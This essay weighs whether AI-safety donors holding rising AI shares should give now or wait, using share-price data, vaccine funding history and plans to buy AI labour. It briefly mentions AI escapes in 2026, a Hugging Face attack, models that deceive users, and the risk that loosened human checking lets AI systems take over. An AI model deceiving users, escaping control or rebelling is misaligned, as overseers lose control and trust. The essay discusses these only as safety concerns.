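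Most staff and founders cannot sell until 180-day lock-ups expire, around May 2027, although *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) mentions a $75 million sale by the chief financial officer. Premise 1 is close to true for those who are locked up, because most of their wealth appeared late and their colleagues will be able to sell at about the same time. A donor with Nvidia shares, however, could have sold on any trading day since 2022.

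The amount of new donations to come also depends on the share price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values the co-founders' charitable pledge at $112 billion, based on the offer price. The pledge was worth about $100 billion at the lowest price since the listing and about $162 billion on 4 December. If the shares rise further, an outside donor who held on to Anthropic shares for that gain will therefore also face more competing money.

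### Investors have gone only part of the way

None of these prices shows that investors expect transformative AI soon. De Acosta and Liu report that Nvidia's sales and profits in the October quarter of 2025 were more than 60% higher than a year earlier. An investor could buy the shares on those results alone, without any view about AI that does most human work. The world economy has not started to double every four years either.

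If full recognition is still to come, the table covers only the early price changes. If recognition multiplied Nvidia's price by another ten, a dollar invested in 2022 would be worth about $80, and more than nine tenths of the gain would have come after December 2026. That later gain would arrive at the same time as Anthropic's donors, and possibly much larger government programmes. The table is good evidence that prices can move years before budgets do, but it doesn't rule out a much larger final rise that comes too late to be useful.

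Prices can also fall while concern about AI grows. Nvidia lost about 43% of its value between 6 October and 4 December 2026, while the European Commission and the British government were stepping up their response to AI. On the day of Anthropic's offering, worries about the outlook for AI pushed American share indexes to seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

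The immediate causes were often commercial. On 4 December investors were reacting to a report that Nvidia would delay its quarterly accounts (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026). They had also learned that OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. Forlini partly attributes the stalled growth to a poorly received model (*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day, so a donor who owns the wrong AI company can lose a lot even when the industry as a whole is growing.

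Recognition could even make AI-linked assets fall. Investors value AI for the profits it may bring, but governments that recognise its dangers may restrict it. If governments agreed to limit the training of large models, companies would need fewer chips and Nvidia's shares would probably drop. A donor who had held those shares while waiting for governments to take AI seriously would then have less money to give, just as public money was arriving.

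A crash could also delay recognition. People who had warned about AI might seem to have fallen for a bubble, and politicians would feel less pressure to act. AI could keep improving during the crash, since slower adoption than investors hoped for can be enough on its own to lower share prices.

Past price swings are a poor guide to how likely this is. Nvidia's volatility, a standard measure of how much a price moves, was about 37% in the year to August 2026, according to *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*. A textbook model with that volatility gives the shares about a 4% chance of losing half their value over a year. But within four months they had fallen by almost half from their peak.

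## Which kinds of spending lose their value, and which keep it?

Once AI progress is obvious to everyone, some kinds of safety work will be much worse value for money, while others will hardly change. Waiting reduces a donation's value most when the project takes years, or when companies and governments will fund the same work as soon as they are alarmed. It reduces the value least for quick projects in causes that stay unpopular. The evidence is mostly judgement and analogy, but the coronavirus vaccines are a case with specific dates and amounts of money.

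### Lead time and other payers

Suppose a donor can fund a project now, or hold shares and fund the same project later. Let p0 be the chance that the project finishes within the window if it starts now, and p1 the chance if it starts later. Let g be the factor by which total spending on that kind of work grows in between. With the same exponent e as before, holding is better only if

R > (p0/p1) × g^e

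The fraction p0/p1 is the cost of lost time, and g^e is the cost of other people's money.

The answer can vary widely, as three examples with invented numbers show when e is 1. Monitoring software might take six months to write, so p0 could be 0.95 and p1 0.9. If AI companies increase spending on it twentyfold, the donor's shares must grow to 21 times their value. A training programme might take five years to pay off, so p0 could be 0.6 and p1 0.25. If spending on training grows fivefold, the shares must grow to 12 times their value. For a one-year study of whether AI systems can suffer, p0 might be 0.9 and p1 0.8. If spending on such studies grows by only half, the shares must grow to 1.7 times their value.

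The table sorts the main kinds of spending in the same way. The entries are rough judgements.

| Kind of spending | Lead time | Who else pays after recognition | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people, founding organisations | Often one to five years | Governments, companies, new donors | High |
| Basic research | Years, sometimes decades | Governments, once its use is clear | High |
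| Safety work companies want | Weeks or months | The companies | High, because others pay |
| Elections | Fixed by the polling date | Allies and opponents | Total for that election |
| Policy advocacy | Years to earn a reputation | Allies and opponents | High for new groups, lower for established ones |
| Checking compliance with treaties | Years | Governments that want a treaty | High |
| Stockpiles and other physical preparation | Months to years | Governments, often after a disaster | High if everyone buys at once |
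| Causes that stay unpopular | Varies | Almost nobody | Low if the work is quick |

The formula leaves out what people learn in the meantime, which can make later work better. It also leaves out early work that makes later money more useful.

### Early work can aim at the wrong target

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on a distant danger does the most good. His case for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of choosing the right work while the danger is still far off. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that the main danger lay elsewhere, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

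Other effects favour early work. One is course setting, because a movement that is training specialists for the wrong problem gains more by correcting this in the first year than in the tenth. Another is self-improvement. A person who is going to take a degree anyway should take it young, and an organisation that becomes better run benefits in every later year.

Growing the movement can have an even larger effect. Ord thought that money earned and invested might buy twice as much work two or three decades later, but that an hour spent recruiting people who then recruit others could very well lead to a hundred hours of work. He warned that a movement may change its values or collapse if it grows too fast, and that growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined.

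The last effect is serial depth. Deep research may need many steps in a fixed order, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least certain about this effect. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, which wouldn't justify starting decades ahead.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on growth, self-improvement and choosing a direction, and leave most research on specific risks until later. Some early research would still help, for example to find out whether a risk was real or to win academic respect for the subject. Although he had no data behind either number, he thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

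A donor with AI shares could cite Ord in support of either choice. He recommends building flexible resources early, and money is one of them, because the donor can later spend it on whatever matters most. He expected investments to grow by only a few per cent a year, whereas Nvidia's shares rose almost eightfold in about two years. But his list also includes advocates and political influence, which a rich donor can't buy quickly.

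Ord also assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey he cited, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, so he had 25 to 35 years in mind. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes 95 times as large in 25 years, but only nine times in 12 years and 1.7 times in three. Researchers can also now test the kind of system they are worried about, which makes nearsightedness less of a problem. Direct research is therefore a better use of money, relative to recruitment, than it was in 2014.

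Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038, with an 80% range from 3 years to 100. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he applies this to a book that takes about five years to have a real impact. He thinks there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He also expects AI safety to be less neglected later, which is another reason to do direct work now and in some cases matters more than the risk of finishing late.

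Shorter forecasts make delay more harmful, though perhaps by less than you would expect. Ord breaks down a forecast by Kokotajlo that implies a 63% chance of transformative AI by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. A project that finishes on the first date has a 37% chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives, compared with 24% on the second. A four-year delay therefore reduces the project's expected value by about a third, and the donor's shares would need to grow to only about 1.5 times their current value to make up for it.

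But that calculation assumes the donor chooses a date in advance. A donor who waits until AI progress is obvious to everyone is waiting for evidence that transformative AI is near. If it is near, a five-year project that starts then is very unlikely to finish in time.

### Many more workers, but later

Nearsightedness favors waiting, while crowding in favors spending early, and estimates by Cotton-Barratt and Ord let us compare the two effects. Suppose, in line with their guesses for a slow takeoff, that the amount of safety work grows 200-fold and better knowledge of the danger makes each hour five times as useful. With an exponent of 1, an extra hour then does one fortieth as much good as it did before the rush.

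This supports their advice to aim early research at fast takeoffs. Their advice about strategy was different, because people who plan for a fast takeoff may miss a chance to slow it down, and a slower takeoff would let all those later workers contribute. A donor who funds policies that slow AI down might therefore achieve more because many more people will be working on safety later.

They accepted that some work is better done in sequence, though they expected the large number of new researchers to make up for this. But if a takeoff lasts five years and the research takes six, extra researchers can't finish it in time unless they find a shorter route.

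Another objection, from a commenter, is that whoever first shapes society's approach to a slow takeoff may keep an advantage. This applies more to laws and institutions than to research, because later arrivals can redo a weak experiment but may have to work within an agency or law that somebody else designed.

### What happened with coronavirus vaccines

Coronaviruses enter human cells using a spike protein, which changes shape as it fuses with the cell. A vaccine can work better if it shows the immune system the shape the spike has before fusion. Researchers worked out this shape for a similar protein in another respiratory virus in 2013, and for a human coronavirus spike in 2016. US government scientists then found two small changes that hold the spike in this shape in SARS and in MERS, a related and deadlier disease, according to *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics*.

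Holley (2020) reports in *Inside the Frantic—and Frustrating—Race to Develop a COVID-19 Vaccine in Texas* that when the new virus appeared, Jason McLellan's team at the University of Texas already knew which changes to make to its spike protein. The team announced its first three-dimensional map of the new spike in February 2020.

The sums are known unusually well. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traces what the American government spent on the type of vaccine that Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech made.

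| Purpose | 1985–2019 | January 2020–March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and applied laboratory science | $89m | $50m |
| Clinical trials listed separately | $27m | $2,258m |
| Vaccine development, including some trials | $220m | none listed |
| Manufacturing capacity | none listed separately | $58m |
| Buying vaccines | none | $29,210m |
| Total | $337m | $31,575m |

Total spending after the pandemic began was 94 times the total for the previous 35 years, but 92% of it went to buying vaccines. Laboratory science received less in total than it had over those 35 years. Because the new money was spent in little more than two years, yearly spending on laboratory science still rose about ninefold, while yearly spending on research and trials together rose about a hundredfold. Most of the new money went to the late stages of a process whose early stages had already been funded.

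The first total makes early spending look better than it was because it includes only money that turned out to be directly related to the vaccines. Lalani and colleagues found another $5.9 billion in research grants with an indirect link, and a donor in 2016 could not have known which of the many virus projects would matter.

Private and public funders did try to prepare. In January 2017, several governments, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust launched CEPI, a coalition that pays for vaccines against epidemics, with an initial $460 million. MERS was one of its first targets. In January 2020, about two weeks after Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genome, CEPI announced funding for three vaccine projects, including Moderna's.

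The American government's main programme, Operation Warp Speed, then paid to shorten the remaining steps. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that vaccine makers started manufacturing before they had finished testing, and that they combined trial phases or ran them at the same time. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to six companies.

Money can shorten some delays. For example, a company can build a factory during a vaccine trial if somebody else bears the risk that the vaccine fails. Years of experience are harder to buy. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly, and finds that lengthy research and trials on other diseases had helped the first two.

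### An extra dollar in 2016, March 2020 and 2021

In 2016 a private dollar could have paid for vaccine work that nobody else would fund. The vaccine developers Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi had made a SARS vaccine that protected laboratory animals, but SARS had stopped spreading and they could not find money to test the vaccine in people. In *Beyond Coronaviruses*, Hotez (2020) told Congress that a few million dollars for trials and stockpiling could have saved $10 billion to $100 billion.

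Hotez, who was asking for money for his own field, called this a return of 10,000 to 100,000 times the investment. At a cost of $3 million, his lower estimate of the savings gives a return of about 3,300 times, and only if a similar virus was certain to appear and the vaccine was certain to work against it. If a donor in 2016 had put the chance of such a virus at 10% and the chance of the vaccine working at 5%, the expected return would have been about $17 for each dollar spent. That is still excellent, but far below the return calculated in hindsight.

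By mid-March 2020, Hotez and Bottazzi's team had at least 20,000 doses of its old SARS vaccine in a freezer but still lacked $3 million. Government agencies were inviting funding applications that would take months, so Hotez and Bottazzi turned to local philanthropists. They said they could start trials within about six weeks of getting the money. Fortune (2020) had reported in February that other companies were reviving SARS work they had shelved after the 2003 outbreak, so early research could keep some of its value even when funders had abandoned it.

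A private donor's advantage in March 2020 was speed, but it did not last long. According to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, the government announced about $1 billion on 5 August for Johnson & Johnson to make and deliver its vaccine. A $3 million gift would have added only 0.3% to that. Even a donor who gave in March could not have recovered the four years in which the Houston team might have tested its vaccine.

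In 2021, another dollar for vaccine development would have done very little in the United States. *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts* reports that by mid-January, 31 million doses had arrived but health workers had given only 12 million. Money for clinics and appointments could have helped more.

In poorer countries, the problem was a shortage of vaccine doses. By February Israel had given more than 78 doses per 100 people, while Pakistan, Bolivia and several others had given fewer than 0.1, according to *How Did We Get Here*. Private money still had uses there, but a donor could not quickly buy doses that manufacturers had already promised to richer governments.

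Other coronaviruses stayed neglected. *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine* reports that MERS still has no approved vaccine, although it has killed 947 of the 2,627 people with confirmed infections. If governments become alarmed about AI systems that hack computers, they may likewise leave other AI dangers to private donors.

The comparison with AI has limits. Researchers could test whether a coronavirus vaccine worked, and even a vaccine that arrived a year into the pandemic saved many lives. A method for controlling AI may be harder to test, and could be useless if it arrives after people have lost control.

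### People, organisations and basic research

The Houston team already had a laboratory and had worked together for twenty years. A donor who wanted to create such a team in March 2020 would have been too late, no matter how much money they offered. In AI safety, Redwood was similarly ready to help after the Hugging Face attack.

Ord's 2026 list of slow but valuable projects includes founding organisations, starting research fields, training students and completing a PhD. In 2009, he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It took 17 years to pass 10,000 members. Ord also recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to create the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete to hire them.

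Once AI progress is obvious to everyone, new funders will probably pay for training too. This makes early spending on training more valuable, because the people trained first can teach the next group and help new funders spend well. Some training is quick, though, so a donor might reasonably hold some money for courses that could still be useful late in the window, such as a three-month course for experienced security engineers.

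Basic research can require a long sequence of steps. Ajeya Cotra, who led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024 and now works at METR, described this problem to 80,000 Hours in October 2025. If a solution needs several insights and each builds on the one before, a hundred AI systems working together can find each insight faster, but they can't start looking for the next one until they have it.

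### Safety work that companies want anyway

Work that protects a company's own products can be done quickly, and the company can afford to pay for it. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. The argument that company spending adjusts to donors' spending applies most strongly to this kind of work. A donor who holds shares for three years to fund ordinary monitoring software will probably find that the companies have already bought it.

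But companies may still do too little of the work that matters most to everyone else. They say they will use advanced AI to make later systems safe, but none has committed a particular share of its AI labour to this, according to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra. She imagines a company whose AI systems do the work of 100,000 very capable people, with only 100 people's worth of that work going to safety. That could be more safety work than the company did before, but far too little given how fast its systems are improving.

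Outside donors can't easily add to this work, because the company controls its best models and computers. Their money may be more useful funding methods that make safety cheaper, or campaigns to make companies commit a fixed share of their AI labour to safety in advance. Cotra doubts that a large company would suddenly reassign most of its AI labour in an emergency, and would prefer the share for safety to rise in steps beforehand.

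### Elections and policy

Political influence can quickly become more expensive. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht (2026) warns that newly rich employees of AI companies may send large sums into American politics through a handful of AI safety groups. This could provoke opponents and make it easy to portray concern about AI as the project of one small circle.

Leicht points to the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, a pro-safety network, supported Alex Bores, while the pro-industry group Leading the Future opposed him. Despite about $19 million of support, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the early favourite. The contest also made AI look like a dangerous subject for other candidates. Leicht thinks opponents can often cancel out the effect of a visible campaign with a fraction of the money.

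He distinguishes between getting politicians to care about AI safety and getting them elected. Money can do a lot to make politicians care, by paying for polling, policy work and a message that suits a particular politician's voters. Once a group has done this well, more money mostly goes to expensive races that it may lose anyway. The value of giving that group another dollar can therefore fall sharply while other useful political groups do not yet exist.

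The case for having money ready is that crises change what politicians will consider. After the escapes of 2026, Britain could quickly give its AI Security Institute another £120 million because the institute already existed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends raising awareness early, so that people need less time to understand the issues when they have to decide. A law that couldn't pass this year may pass after a disaster if someone has already drafted it and found supporters.

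Leicht accepts that late money could do a lot of good, but only if groups with experienced staff, a record in Washington and tested messages are ready to receive it. He advises future donors to say now what they would fund, and established funders to start the groups that will use the money. Most Anthropic employees can't sell their shares until around May 2027, months after the new Congress takes its seats. A group founded then would have less than a year before the first 2028 presidential primaries.

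People who favour a single well-funded campaign can reasonably reply that a law needs a majority, and small groups with different demands may never win one. Leicht's main example also reflects his own preferences. He liked the draft Great American AI Act, which would have strengthened federal oversight of AI in exchange for overriding many state laws, and he regrets that the main safety groups attacked it. Those groups expected to get a better deal later, and if they were right, their discipline was an advantage.

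Neither side's argument implies that political money becomes worthless once AI progress is obvious to everyone. A donation that comes too late for one election can still affect the next. The loss from waiting is the time a new group could have spent building trust, and this loss is smaller for established groups.

### Work that has to begin before a crisis

In the same interview, Cotra suggested starting early on the work that advanced AI will be worst at when the danger arrives. She expects AI to be best at tasks where success is visible quickly, such as writing code, and worse at running a year-long project with thousands of people. Her main examples of early work are physical infrastructure, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, and social agreement on ideas like a treaty between the United States and China. She also wants governments to remove rules that make it hard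 for them to use AI, so that regulators don't fall far behind the companies they oversee.

Reusable masks are an example of physical preparation that is better bought early. A good one costs about $10 and works for six months without a new filter. Masks for 50 million essential workers would cost about $500 million, not including storage and delivery, which a large donor could pay for today. Once a pandemic has started, every country wants the same masks from the same factories, so each dollar buys fewer of them and they arrive later. Buying early wastes little money because the masks can be stored for 20 years.

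Treaties have a similar problem. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Kokotajlo's proposal for a deal in which the United States and China would slow AI development and check each other's compliance. Inspectors might need to count chips, examine data centres and confirm that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model. Engineers have to invent and test inspection methods that both governments trust.

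If leaders suddenly want an AI treaty but have no way to check compliance, a large budget may not produce a method while they are still willing to sign. Even simple methods have taken years of thought. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could show they were keeping some promises by cutting retired bombers apart in the open, where the other side could see the wreckage from the air.

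Companies have little reason to pay for work that prepares for a treaty, and governments may not pay for it until they want one. Cotra points out that even then, AI could suggest terms, but officials from both countries would still have to meet and agree. Early money would help most if it produced working inspection methods and helped people on both sides get to know each other in advance.

### Causes that stay unpopular

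Some problems may attract little money even when everyone is worried about AI. Cotra expects that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, will do most of the serious thinking about whether AI systems deserve moral consideration and about the risk that one set of values becomes fixed for millions of years. Customers don't pay AI companies to study moral philosophy, and few voters ask for it.

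Spending on these subjects may therefore grow slowly while AI shares rise, which is the best situation for a donor who has held the shares. A short research project could be as neglected after AI progress becomes obvious as it was before, and the donor may be able to buy AI labour to do part of it. The MERS vaccine shows that money for a famous danger does not always spread to related but less famous ones.

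However, it is hard to predict which causes will stay unpopular. Ten years ago, AI governance and the idea that AI might escape human control were both obscure. An unpopular cause can also have a deadline. Forethought recommends early work on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space, because governments may need rules for both soon after an intelligence explosion begins. If they write those rules in a hurry, a donor who saved money for either subject may find it still neglected but the main decisions already made.

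## Could money be worth more after recognition than before?

Money saved until AI progress is obvious could do more good per dollar if AI can by then do work that donors now have to hire people for. Tests in 2026 partly support this. AI agents did well at safety research when there was a clear measure of success, but they were poor at judging which research proposals were better. Donors can already buy AI labour by paying for computing time, so its usefulness alone is not a reason to wait. The best reason to wait depends on the donor's goal.

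### The case for saving

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that money could be worth more after recognition in a conversation that Forethought published in July 2026. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because share prices do not seem to reflect what is coming. They would spend most of the money during an intelligence explosion, when AI does most AI research and progress becomes much faster.

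Stein-Perlman also thinks a good investor can expect to more than double their money each year. Money that exactly doubles every year grows tenfold in a little over three years and a hundredfold in six to seven. A commenter on Carol N's post doubted that such returns were so easy to get, arguing that anyone who could earn them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street.

With a hundredfold return, holding would do more good than spending early, even if each dollar did only a fiftieth as much good as before. But other donors own the same shares, and with an exponent of 1 their growing budgets cancel the whole gain. The case for holding therefore depends on later spending achieving things that early spending can't.

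Organisations now struggle to turn money into work quickly. One that wants to double in size has to recruit suitable people, train them and find managers for them. MacAskill and Davidson argue that AI systems that can fully replace human workers would remove this bottleneck, since the organisation could rent more computers instead.

Returns would then diminish more slowly, because donors would no longer run out of the best people. If every worker is a copy of the same AI system, the ten-thousandth is as skilled as the first, though the problems left for it are still less important.

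MacAskill and Davidson also expect software and legal advice to become cheap compared with land and energy once AI can do intellectual work cheaply. Large institutions will be slow to adapt, and donors who adapt faster could find "crazy philanthropic bargains". For instance, patents let inventors charge high prices for years as a reward for expensive research, which would stop making sense if AI could do the same research for a few thousand dollars. A donor might then pay for AI to find an unpatented alternative to an expensive drug.

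But cheaper medicine does not reduce the risk from AI, and much of this case is about philanthropy in general. The uses closest to safety are part of what MacAskill and Davidson call "differential intellectual development", using AI systems as researchers to speed up chosen fields. Their examples are biodefence, information security and interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI system). They also list subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics and social choice theory (the study of how groups should make decisions).

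### Is there a deadline?

Saved money would be useless if spending could no longer help after AGI arrived. MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors should not treat AGI as a hard deadline, and two other papers support this. Daniel Eth and Davidson, in a paper listed in Forethought's *Our research*, point out that training an AI system from scratch takes months and that improving AI methods often requires expensive experiments. They think there may be ways around both constraints. In another paper, Davidson argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

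A donor who starts buying AI labour in the first month of a two-year explosion has time for several rounds of research, each building on the one before, but in a two-month explosion there may be time for only one.

But some decisions will come early. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and urged governments to act. The year before, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had argued in a paper for Forethought that people cannot always leave the problems of an intelligence explosion to later AI systems. The paper has a section on windows of opportunity that close early. So even on MacAskill's view, some of the money has to be spent early.

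Nobody knows when the explosion would start, either. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A donor who saves for the explosion could wait one year or fourteen.

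Anthropic's staff may have little need to choose between giving early and giving during an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, reported in November that Anthropic had said in its share prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. If that happens soon, an intelligence explosion could be under way by May 2027, when most of them can sell their shares.

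### How a donor would buy AI labour

Stein-Perlman sees two obvious ways to spend almost unlimited sums. One is to buy AI labour for safety work during an intelligence explosion. The other is to buy control of distant galaxies afterwards, if property rights survive and wealth can buy that control. Stein-Perlman thinks buying galaxies would do less good than giving to AI safety does now, even for a donor whose share of the world's wealth had grown 100 times. AI labour looks more promising, but Stein-Perlman is unsure whether donors could spend the equivalent of $10 billion today on it effectively.

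A donor might pay a research group's computing bill. The group would choose a problem, such as stopping a model from deceiving its users, and decide how to measure success. Hundreds of copies of an AI system would then propose methods, write code and run experiments. People would check the most promising results and pass them to AI companies.

Cotra has a similar plan on a larger scale. During an intelligence explosion, she would redirect AI labour from making AI more powerful to protective work, including AI safety and defence against biological and cyber attacks. She told 80,000 Hours that the main difficulty is that people slow the work down if they check everything the AI systems produce, but may give the systems the power to take over if they stop checking.

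The need to check results could limit how much a donor can usefully spend. Suppose 100 experts can each check 200 results a year, and AI produces each result for $1,000. The experts can then check 20,000 results a year, which cost $20 million to produce. A donor who spends $1 billion in a year gets a million results, and 98% of them go unchecked that year.

The parts of a project that AI cannot do also limit the gain. If people and physical experiments account for a fifth of the cost, and AI makes everything else 100 times cheaper, the whole project becomes only about five times cheaper.

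How much an outside donor could do depends on the kind of work. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* separates empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, and outsiders can do much of it on models that anyone can download. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to achieve it. It relies on judgement, so its results are harder to check. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system safer, and donors would need the owner's cooperation to do this for the most advanced systems.

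### What AI could do in 2026

The most encouraging evidence comes from research at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

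Donors could fund similar work without asking an AI company for access, because the models were open. But the agents were fixing problems that people had already identified and knew how to measure. Finding a failure that nobody has noticed is harder, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a much more capable one.

*TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested judgement instead. Models chose between two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, luck could move a score by about ten points in either direction, so 60% is weak evidence of skill. Newer models did no better. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other models had scored near chance.

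The model may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the experts. Poor judgement may also do less harm than it seems to. Suppose one proposal in each pair would do 10 units of good and the other 1 unit. A donor who picks the better one 77% of the time does an average of 7.9 units of good, and a donor who picks it 60% of the time does 6.4. Relying on the model would lose about a fifth of the good, but a large enough fall in the cost of research could make up for that.

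Models choose much better when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. A donor could therefore already trust AI with much of the search for a solution, but would still want people to decide which problems matter.

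OpenAI's figures cover a wider range of research work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

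Small improvements in these rates can make a large difference to a long project. Suppose a project has five such tasks, and failing any of them stops it. If agents have a 46% chance of success at each task, they finish the project unaided 2% of the time, compared with 31% if the chance is 79%. A donor who waits a year or two may therefore be able to buy whole projects that agents cannot complete today. I think this is the best evidence for keeping some money back.

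But donors can already spend large sums on AI labour. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If 1,000 safety researchers outside the companies used as much, the bill would be $600 million a year, about a third of what private donors expect to give in 2026.

### Could donors buy enough computing?

Whether AI labour can absorb billions depends partly on whether results keep improving as people spend more on a single problem. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), published by Forethought, James Tillman describes a model that learned to reason with at most 100,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, per task. If it had been trained with the earliest methods of this kind, its results would stop improving at about that length. Some newer models seem to keep improving far beyond their training length. Tillman thinks AI companies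 began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

For a donor, this could determine whether spending another $1 million on a hard problem buys a better answer. Tillman thinks the gains are probably easiest to extend in subjects like mathematics and hacking, where small steps forward are easy to recognise. They are probably harder to extend in conceptual safety research, because even experts often disagree about whether an idea is progress.

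If more computing keeps producing better results, AI companies will want more of it too. Tillman expects them to spend huge amounts on computing as they race towards particular goals, and donors would compete with them for the same chips. If the price of computing rose fourfold, $10 billion would buy only what $2.5 billion buys now. A company might also keep its best model for its own research and refuse to sell access at any price.

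Donors could try to secure computing power in advance, which Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends for important research. A long contract would protect a donor from rising prices, though probably not from a government that took over the data centre in an emergency.

Even very rich donors would be small buyers compared with technology companies. Their $10 billion would be a fortieth of the $400 billion a year assumed earlier for the companies. But if the companies put 1% of their money into safety, the donors would more than triple total safety spending, from $4 billion to $14 billion.

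Whether donors would add that much depends on what they buy. Companies want secure systems and models that behave predictably, so donors who pay for information security or interpretability may partly replace money that companies would have spent anyway. Population ethics and social choice theory have no obvious commercial buyer, but research on them is also cheap. If 200 researchers in these subjects used AI at OpenAI's rate, they would need $120 million of AI labour a year. The most neglected work may therefore not be able to use the billions that large donors are thinking of saving.

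Another possible use for late money is to pay AI systems to cooperate. Elliott Thornley and MacAskill's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to prefer a good chance of a modest payment over a small chance of a successful rebellion. Companies would have to develop and use the training method before the payments were made, so a donor who saved money for the payments would be relying on somebody else to have funded the research in time.

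### The doubts that MacAskill and Davidson raise

MacAskill and Davidson discuss several problems with their own case. For example, new money might crowd out the saver's, spending too much could attract people who only want the money, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities for philanthropy.

MacAskill worries that the whole argument might fail if people can learn to give well only through real-world experience, one step at a time. AI can read a thousand grant applications in an afternoon, but if it takes two years to see whether a new organisation works, a donor has to wait that long to learn from the grant. Carol N thinks that donors who move quickly from small sums to huge ones generally don't give that well.

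Another problem is value drift: a donor who intends to spend money on safety may later want to spend it on something else. If there is a 5% chance of this each year, a donor can expect 86% of the money to still be available for safety after three years. After the 14 years until Erdil's median date, the figure is 49%, so the investment has to roughly double to make up for the drift.

MacAskill and Davidson discuss one remedy, which is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution limits how it can be spent. In Forethought's October follow-up conversation, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving to other people. Handing over the money could reduce drift, but strict rules would also make it harder to act on what people learn before it is spent.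 For example, a foundation restricted to biosecurity might be unable to respond if a different danger turned out to be more urgent.

They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Forethought's *Follow our research* lists the July conversation under the title *Should Large Donors Save for the Intelligence Explosion?* One likely reason is that small donors can give everything now without using up the good opportunities. According to Carol N., MacAskill put the current opportunities at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $500 million a year, a donor with $10 billion would need 20 years to give it all away, while a donor with $100,000 could do so today.

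### Five per cent or half

In an August 2026 reply, Carol N proposed that large donors spend 30–50% of their current budget before the end of 2029. According to the post, MacAskill suggested about 5% in a draft.

The two proposals differ much more in how much they provide for early work than in how much they leave for later. Suppose a donor has $1 billion in shares that will grow tenfold. Spending 5% now provides $50 million early and leaves $9.5 billion for later. Spending half provides $500 million early and leaves $5 billion for later, which is ten times as much for early work and a little over half as much for late work. If returns diminish in both periods and neither is far more important than the other, this is a good reason to prefer Carol N's figure.

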